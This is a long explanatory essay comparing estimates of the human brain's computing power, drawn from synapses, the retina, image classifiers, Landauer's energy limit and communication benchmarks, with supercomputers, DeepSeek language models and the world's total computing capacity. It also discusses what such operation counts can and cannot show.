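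The networks may also be much larger than necessary, as research on them was at an early stage. The salamander network processes black-and-white patches of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier using half as many FLOP/s can name the main object in ten colour pictures per second, each with about 20 times as many pixels. Moravec's programs also had an easier task, since they only had to find edges and motion, not reproduce the timing of spikes.

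Scaling up from the retina by size could also underestimate the computing power needed to match the rest of the brain. The retina probably learns less than the cortex, has fewer connections, and passes signals mostly in one direction.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, can also be compared with EfficientNet-B2, the classifier just mentioned, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, it includes the right category about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person does. Each photograph takes 10⁹ FLOP. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

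Some evidence suggests that artificial neural networks and the visual cortex work alike. Networks trained to classify photographs are among the best predictors of neural activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. In the primary visual cortex (V1), which handles early visual processing, one such network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in activity. Both the networks and the visual cortex contain units that respond to edges at particular angles.

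To turn this into a figure for the brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain does the classifier's job, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to do it as well as a person in all conditions:

whole brain = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × enlargement ÷ share of the brain

| Part of the cortex doing the job | Share of the brain's neurons | Enlargement | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
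| 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3×10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith says he pulled the 1,000-fold enlargement "out of thin air". Classifiers often fail on photographs unlike the ones they were trained on, and nobody knows how large a network would need to be to avoid this.

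The share of the brain is just as uncertain, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements. In one set of recordings from monkeys, the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half of the V1 neurons. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on the task chosen, since a network that locates each object in a picture as well as naming it can take 300 times as many FLOP as one that only names objects.

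He concludes only that his main range is probably not much too low. If the whole brain needed much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, even 1% of V1 would have to do the work of about a thousand EfficientNet-B2s.

### The energy ceiling

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. Suppose a circuit resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, goes down. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do by taking in heat. This is Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961:

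minimum energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy per erasure is 3×10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this gives a limit of 7×10²¹ erasures per second. The true limit is lower, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to maintenance.

This limits erasures, and turning it into a ceiling on FLOP/s takes two assumptions. Every useful operation in the brain must erase at least one bit, or use as much energy as erasing one, and a single FLOP must be enough to reproduce that operation. Stricter assumptions give lower ceilings:

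| Assumption | Ceiling, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP erases one bit | 7×10²¹ |
| Each FLOP replaces two 8-bit numbers with one, which erases eight bits | 9×10²⁰ |
| Each FLOP uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel | 2×10²⁰ |
| Each FLOP erases 512 bits, as an 8-bit multiplication does in an efficient digital circuit | 1×10¹⁹ |

Scaling up the deep network that imitates a single neuron to the whole brain would require 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, which is below the highest upper limit but above all the others.

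A machine can perform far below its ceiling. For one of Summit's V100 chips, which uses 300 watts, the same calculation allows 10²³ erasures per second. The chip reaches about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in low precision, a billionth of that number.

The assumption about erasure is open to doubt because a computer can, in principle, do any calculation without erasing anything. Adding 58 and 23 loses information if the computer keeps only the answer, 81. If it also keeps the 23, it can recover the 58. The number of erasures is also a poor measure of how hard a calculation is. David Wallace, who advised Carlsmith on the physics, gave the example of factoring a large number that is the product of two primes. Each such number has only one pair of prime factors, so the task requires no erasure, yet it takes a great many FLOP.

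Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing information, thinks the brain may contain processes of this kind that matter to its computing, though he sees no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are attempting. Paul Christiano added that if such mechanisms were available to evolution, brains might have used them from the start.

The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel were more confident in the ceiling. Riedel argued that the brain has to discard a lot of information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye but may lead to a single decision about which way to dodge a rock. The brain's known mechanisms also use far more energy than the minimum needed to erase a bit, with one spike in the cortex using more than ten billion times that amount.

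Carlsmith found this last kind of evidence the most persuasive. It shows that the brain's parts are wasteful, which would make a low figure likely even without Landauer's principle. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

### Measuring communication

Computers also have to move information between their parts, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers on this basis. It uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from the supercomputer benchmark Graph 500. The benchmark builds a huge network of random links, picks 64 starting points, and follows the links outwards from each. The score is the number of links followed per second. The test involves little arithmetic, so the result depends mostly on how quickly the machine can find data scattered through its memory.

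AI Impacts treats each synapse in the brain as a link, or edge, and each spike through a synapse as following that link once. It multiplies 1.8×10¹⁴ to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The American supercomputer Sequoia held the record in 2014 with 2.3×10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of this range.

AI Impacts considered communication a fairer basis than arithmetic for comparing brains with computers. In large computers, moving data often takes more resources than calculating with it. The brain seems similar, since it uses at least 10% of its energy to send signals along axons. Spikes carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance communication and are fairly easy to quantify, whereas nobody knows how many operations the brain performs. Custom chips can also speed up arithmetic a great deal, but AI Impacts expected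 them to help less with communication.

The comparison is still rough. The largest benchmark networks have 2×10¹² points with an average of 32 links each, while the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with several thousand links each. A spike may also carry more information than one step of the search, because its timing can matter. AI Impacts expected both differences to have little effect.

Converting TEPS to FLOP/s adds a much larger uncertainty. At the median ratio for eight supercomputers, the brain's range becomes 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This implies about 530 FLOP for every spike through a synapse, five times the most that Carlsmith allows. The ratio also depends on the computers chosen, and newer machines with more arithmetic units for the same communication speed would give the brain a higher figure.

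Christiano suggested comparing how many bytes are moved per second instead. If neurons fire about once a second and the timing of a spike matters to the nearest millisecond, each spike carries about 10 bits. He estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3×10¹¹ to other chips. If evolution was about as good at optimizing computation as communication, the brain should need no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

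Comparing memory gives a very different estimate. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3×10¹⁷ to 3×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

### Kurzweil's figure

Charts that show the brain as a single point often use Ray Kurzweil's figure of 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he gives in Edge's *The Singularity*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and by an assumed 200 calculations per second per connection.

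Kurzweil also estimated the brain's computing power from function. Lloyd Watts's software for locating sounds needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and Kurzweil assumed that 0.1% of the brain does the same work. The whole brain would then need about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which is 1/200 of his better-known figure.

### The estimates together

| Method | Figure per second | Height at 1 cm per factor of ten | Main assumption |
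|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP | 13 to 17 cm | Each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP |
| Kurzweil's count of connections | 2×10¹⁶ calculations | 16.3 cm | Each connection does 200 calculations per second |
| Robot vision and the retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ instructions | 14 cm | Brain tissue does as much work as the same volume of retina |
| Deep-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP | 16 to 20 cm | The networks are no larger than necessary |
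| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP | 13 to 17.5 cm | Classifying images takes 0.003% to 1% of the brain |
| Energy ceiling | At most 7×10²¹ FLOP | 21.8 cm | Each useful operation erases a bit, and one FLOP can replace it |
| Communication | 0.18×10¹⁴ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS | 13.3 to 14.8 cm | A spike is equivalent to one step of a search |
| Communication, converted | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP | 16 to 17.5 cm | The brain has the same balance as eight supercomputers |
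| Bytes moved, compared with a V100 | At most 10¹⁴ FLOP | 14 cm | Evolution built equally well for communication and computation |

Several of these estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The synapse range, Kurzweil's figure and both TEPS rows all multiply a number of synapses by a rate per second. AI Impacts describes its measure as relatively independent of estimates based on computation, but its TEPS figure is just the number of spikes through synapses. Christiano's comparison uses the firing rate but not the number of synapses.

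Neither Moravec's volume-based figure nor the estimate from the visual cortex uses either number. The estimate from deep-network models of the retina scales up from retina to brain in the same way as Moravec's, so if the cortex does ten times as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, both results are ten times too low. The energy ceiling depends only on the brain's power consumption and temperature, but it is not entirely independent of the synapse range, because the firing rates used to calculate that range are also based partly on the brain's energy use.

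Three largely independent ways to estimate the brain's computing power remain, based on synapses, the retina and the visual cortex. If the retina estimate is scaled by anything except synapses, the three ranges overlap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second. Two of the ranges span at least four orders of magnitude, so some overlap was likely even if all three are wrong.

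## What an operation count says about a brain, and what it leaves out

A chart that puts the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could mean any of these:

- A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do everything a brain does, given the right software.
- A computer with less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could not.
- The brain itself performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second.

Most of the evidence about brains concerns how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does. Charts tend to show that estimate as the brain's own speed, as if it had been measured directly.

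### Enough, required and performed

Carlsmith argues only that certain amounts of computing power are enough to do tasks as well as a brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

He uses a bridge to explain the difference between what is enough and what is required. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across a river that already has a bridge. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need half as many. If the old bridge is steel, you can still work out how many bricks would do the same job. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge equals has no answer until you explain what you want the number for.

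"Equivalent to a brain" has several possible meanings. It could mean the fewest FLOP/s that would do the brain's tasks by any method, which is hard to work out from the brain alone because it is a single example. It could mean the FLOP/s needed to do those tasks in a brain-like way, but that figure depends on how brain-like the method must be. Or it could mean the FLOP/s needed by a system that engineers could realistically find and train.

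One working example shows that an amount of computing power is enough for a task, but showing that the amount is required means ruling out every more efficient method. Paul Christiano suggested a partial way around this. He expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. If he is right, the minimum needed to match the brain is not far below what the brain's own method needs. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

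Published lists often mix these meanings. Wikipedia's *Computer performance by orders of magnitude* gives 2×10¹⁶ as "roughly the hardware-equivalent of the human brain" and 3.68×10¹⁶ as the computing power needed to simulate one in real time. It lists the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 between them, with a measured LINPACK score of 3.39×10¹⁶. PC Gamer's *ORNL's Summit is the most powerful supercomputer in the world* puts the brain itself at 250 to 1,000 petaflops, next to Summit's low-precision results, without explaining what is being counted for the brain.

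### Two places for one person

A person multiplying with pen and paper is nearly 18 orders of magnitude slower than 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the same person appears in two places on the chart.

Both figures can be right, because the lower one is how fast a person does a computer's work and the higher one is how fast a computer would have to be to do a person's. In the caption to his chart of speed and memory, Moravec explains that a computer with 100 million MIPS could be programmed to imitate a human or another computer of similar size, but a human could not imitate that computer. He thought this flexibility might make a general-purpose machine use ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task, so part of the brain's high figure may be the extra computing needed to do a specialised organ's work on general-purpose hardware.

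Another fair objection is that a chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can multiply and add whatever numbers a programmer gives it, while a synapse can only do its own job. That is a good reason not to label spikes as FLOP. Wasted effort in the brain doesn't make the comparison meaningless, though, because chip ratings also include a lot of useless work, such as multiplying by zero.

### Differences between brains and computers

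Brains are analogue, noisy and highly parallel, and they have no standard clock. But Carlsmith says his estimates require only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could do the same tasks as the brain, not that the brain does anything resembling a FLOP. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour.

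Carlsmith assumes, without defending the claim, that computers can do everything a brain can. Some people, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose, have doubted this. He also leaves consciousness out of his definition, except to the extent that it consists in producing certain outputs from certain inputs. If a task needs a body, Carlsmith counts only the brain's part in it.

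A more serious problem is how little anyone knows about how brains process information. Carlsmith noticed that some experts start with a simple model of the neuron and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with all the biological detail and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Because there is so little evidence either way, the estimate depends largely on the starting point.

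### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator built from this map could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

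Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and the three games as behaviours:

| Method | Result on the chip | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and the other 385 stopped one or two | A transistor does a simple job, such as part of an addition, which a particular game happens to need |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the picture | Some switched on more often at certain levels of pixel brightness | The five examples had no direct role in setting the brightness |
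| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real connections between regions | The method missed other connections |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns matching the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Neither explains how the chip carries out instructions |

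An engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. None of the methods led to that description, even with a perfect wiring diagram and a complete record of every transistor.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Neurons are far more complicated than transistors and have many more inputs, and evolution works differently from a design team. The games were also a narrow test because the simulation only covered starting them up. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that a processor can be explained as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether a brain can.

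Jonas and Kording did not estimate the chip's speed, but a rough calculation shows how far off an estimate could be if it used the method people apply to brains. The Atari's chip ran at 1.19 million cycles per second. If a tenth of its transistors switched on in each cycle, that would be 4.2×10⁸ switching events per second. Yet the chip completed only about 3.5×10⁵ instructions per second, because each took several cycles. Counting switching events would therefore overstate the instruction rate by a factor of about 1,200, and an observer who didn't know about instructions could not correct the figure.

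The transistor-level simulator of the same chip was too slow to play the games for any reasonable length of time. Ordinary emulators, which imitate the chip's instructions and ignore its transistors, ran Atari games at full speed on home computers in the 1990s. An estimate of the necessary computing power based on the transistors would therefore have been enough to run the games, but far higher than they required.

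This supports Carlsmith's cautious wording, though it doesn't prove his range. The simulator worked because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. If neurons do important work that current models leave out, a computer built to his estimate could fall short of what a brain can do.

### Memory, communication, software and training

Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that the computer has enough memory and communication capacity to keep its arithmetic units busy. He warns that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers could match a brain.

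Memory limited the brain simulation run by Eugene Izhikevich, the neuroscientist who developed the Izhikevich neuron model. Storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, using extra computation to make up for the missing memory.

A FLOP/s figure also leaves out communication, which may cost more than arithmetic. AI Impacts estimated that hardware able to move information as fast as a brain does would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour at the prices of the time. At its 2015 price of $3 per billion FLOP/s, hardware for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $3 million, or about $114 per hour over three years. The two prices come from different kinds of hardware, and the second excludes electricity, but communication could still easily have been the larger expense.

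An operation count also leaves out the software, which AI systems get mostly from training. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP for one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games.

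### Summit and the brain in a textbook

In the standard university textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (2020) include a table comparing the supercomputer Summit, a human brain and a typical personal computer of 2019. They conclude that computers have a cycle time a million times faster than the brain's, but that the brain has far more storage and more connections than even a high-end personal computer. The largest supercomputers match the brain on some measures.

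A computer's cycle takes about a billionth of a second. The brain's equivalent would be about a thousandth of a second, roughly the length of a spike. However, neurons fire in only a tiny fraction of these cycles.

Russell and Norvig also note that supercomputers reached petaFLOPs in 2008 and exaFLOPs in 2018. The 2008 milestone was in 64-bit arithmetic, but Summit reached the 2018 one in low-precision arithmetic. Frontier became the first supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic in 2022.

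Russell and Norvig call the comparison in their textbook's table "crude" and think that raw numbers like these are "not especially informative". They argue that "without the right theory, faster machines just give you the wrong answer faster", so even a computer of almost unlimited capacity would need conceptual breakthroughs.

Progress since then suggests that they underrated hardware. Larger training runs have produced many new abilities, even though no one has a full theory of intelligence. The same chapter reports that the computation used to train leading machine-learning systems grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Still, training is a way to produce software, so they were right that fast hardware is not enough.

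According to Blinkist's *Human Compatible Book Summary*, Stuart Russell's book also compares Summit with the brain, and puts Summit slightly ahead in raw computing power but with a million times the energy use. The energy ratio is about right, since Summit's 13 megawatts are 650,000 times the brain's 20 watts. But the slight lead in computing power depends on the brain performing around 10¹⁷ operations per second. If 10¹⁵ is enough, Summit had 200 times the computing power needed, even in 64-bit arithmetic. A single Nvidia H100 chip, running at its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would deliver 10¹⁵ operations per second using about 350 watts, only 18 times as much power as the brain uses.

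### Brain figures as hardware budgets

Moravec and Kurzweil made these estimates to forecast when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. They knew that software mattered too and made separate arguments about it.

Moravec thought weak hardware had held AI back. For several decades, advanced AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, which he considered equal to an insect's computing power. Computers got cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast, so researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. If he was right about the insect, these programs could not have matched people, however clever their design.

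A forecast can also be useful despite large errors. Moravec found that the time for computing power to double had fallen from two years to one. At one year per doubling, an error of a factor of ten shifts the forecast by just over three years. Carlsmith's whole range of four orders of magnitude covers 13 years at that rate, or 27 at two years per doubling. That range is narrow enough to forecast that the hardware will arrive within decades, but too wide to determine whether it already exists.

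AI Impacts quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's forecasts of when $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, their figure for simulating the spikes of individual neurons. They expected this no earlier than 2042 based on trends in ordinary computers, or 2019 based on trends in supercomputers. A GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 for $1,599, is rated at 1.32×10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so about 760 of them would reach 10¹⁸ for $1.2 million. Reaching it in 32-bit arithmetic would take about $19 million worth of cards. If low precision is good enough, the forecast based on ordinary computers was about 20 years too late.

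Carlsmith's research was also meant to help Open Philanthropy forecast when AI might be able to do various human tasks. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis to study when training such systems would be feasible. Cotra's use of it partly answers the objection about software, because an estimate of what training requires includes much of the work of producing the software.

### A test against AI models

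AI models now do many things that only people could do when Moravec and Kurzweil made their estimates, so their computing needs provide another check. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a series of language models, starting in late 2024, that have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion of them for each token. Each of these takes about two operations. At 50 tokens per second, the model therefore needs:

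37×10⁹ × 2 × 50 = 3.7×10¹² FLOP/s

This estimate leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. It is about a third of the low end of Carlsmith's range. At the speed of ordinary speech, which is about three tokens per second rather than fifty, the model would need only 2×10¹¹ FLOP/s.

One of Carlsmith's sample tasks was to get a perfect score on the Putnam, a six-hour mathematics competition for university students. In 2025 a DeepSeek model of this size scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. It wrote and checked many proofs for each problem, so it used far more computation than generating a single stream of text would. Running a thousand streams at once would need 3.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range.

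These results show that a few trillion FLOP/s are enough for fluent writing, translation and a good deal of programming, but not that they are enough for everything a brain does. A text model doesn't see, balance or move a hand, and its parameters stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from experience as a person does.

To estimate the whole brain's computing power, we would need to know what share of the brain does the same task as the model. If we guess 10%, the whole brain would need about 4×10¹³ FLOP/s, and if we guess 1%, about 4×10¹⁴. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons using AI systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity.

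A model's failures are harder to interpret than its successes, because it may fail from poor training rather than too little computing power. DeepSeek's V3 model solved 39% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Its R1 model, which has the same size and design but additional training in step-by-step reasoning, solved 80%. R1 writes much longer answers, so it uses more FLOP in total, but it needs no more FLOP/s to write at the same speed. V3's failures on those problems therefore weren't evidence that its FLOP/s were too low.

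The strongest models of 2026 can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, far longer than the hour in Carlsmith's example. Their developers don't publish how many parameters the models use per token, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for these models.

A FLOP/s figure also leaves out memory capacity and bandwidth, as the DeepSeek models show. At 50 tokens per second, one stream uses only 0.2% of an H100's rated 8-bit speed. But at 8 bits each, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than the memory of eight H100s, and reading 37 gigabytes per token uses over half of one H100's memory bandwidth. A brain has 150 to 1,500 times as many synapses as each model has parameters.

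Training V3 took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years would perform 9.5×10²³, about a third as many. The difference in the amount of text is much greater. A person reading 250 words per minute nonstop for 30 years would get through about 5 billion tokens, while V3 trained on 14.8 trillion. So even if the model matches a person on some task with less computing power, it needed thousands of times as much text to reach that level.

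### How many brains are the world's computers?

Hilbert and López compared the world's general-purpose computers of 2007 with the brains of 64 people. They divided 6.4×10¹⁸ instructions per second by 10¹⁷, their figure for the maximum number of nerve impulses in one brain per second. This treats one impulse as one instruction. It also uses a maximum for the brain, whereas Carlsmith estimates an average of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Dividing by his range would give 6,400 to 640,000 people.

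AI Impacts estimated that the world's computers had a total capacity of 2×10²⁰ to 1.5×10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2015. It divided this by 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of the brain estimates it had found, and got 200 to 1,500 human minds. The lowest brain estimate, 3×10¹³, and the top of the world total gave 50 million minds, equal to a little under 1% of the world's population. With the highest brain estimate, 10²⁵, all the world's computers could have run less than a thousandth of one mind.

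AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date. Taking a median was also questionable, because the estimates are for different tasks. The low figure is for doing what a brain does by any efficient method, while figures around 10²⁵ are for simulating the chemistry inside neurons. A median of the two kinds depends mostly on how many estimates of each kind people have published.

More recent totals give much larger numbers of brains:

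| Computing capacity, operations per second | At 10¹³ per brain | At 10¹⁵ per brain | At 10¹⁸ per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 count, 8-bit: 3×10²² | 3 billion | 30 million | 30,000 |
| All computers at the end of 2026, 32-bit: 1×10²² | 1 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |
| All computers at the end of 2026, 8-bit: 1.7×10²³ | 17 billion | 170 million | 170,000 |

The answer varies by a factor of 100,000 depending on the brain figure used, but only by a factor of 17 depending on the world total. Measured in 8-bit arithmetic, the world's computers have twice the capacity of all living people if each brain is rated at 10¹³, and about the capacity of a small city's population if each is rated at 10¹⁸.

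Memory limits would lower these numbers sharply. The AI chips in the first row have about 100 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, or 1.5×10¹⁸ bytes in total. At one byte per synapse, they could hold only 1,500 to 15,000 different brains, even if they could do enough arithmetic for 30 million. Copies of the same brain could share most of their memory, much as AI companies already serve many users from one copy of a model.
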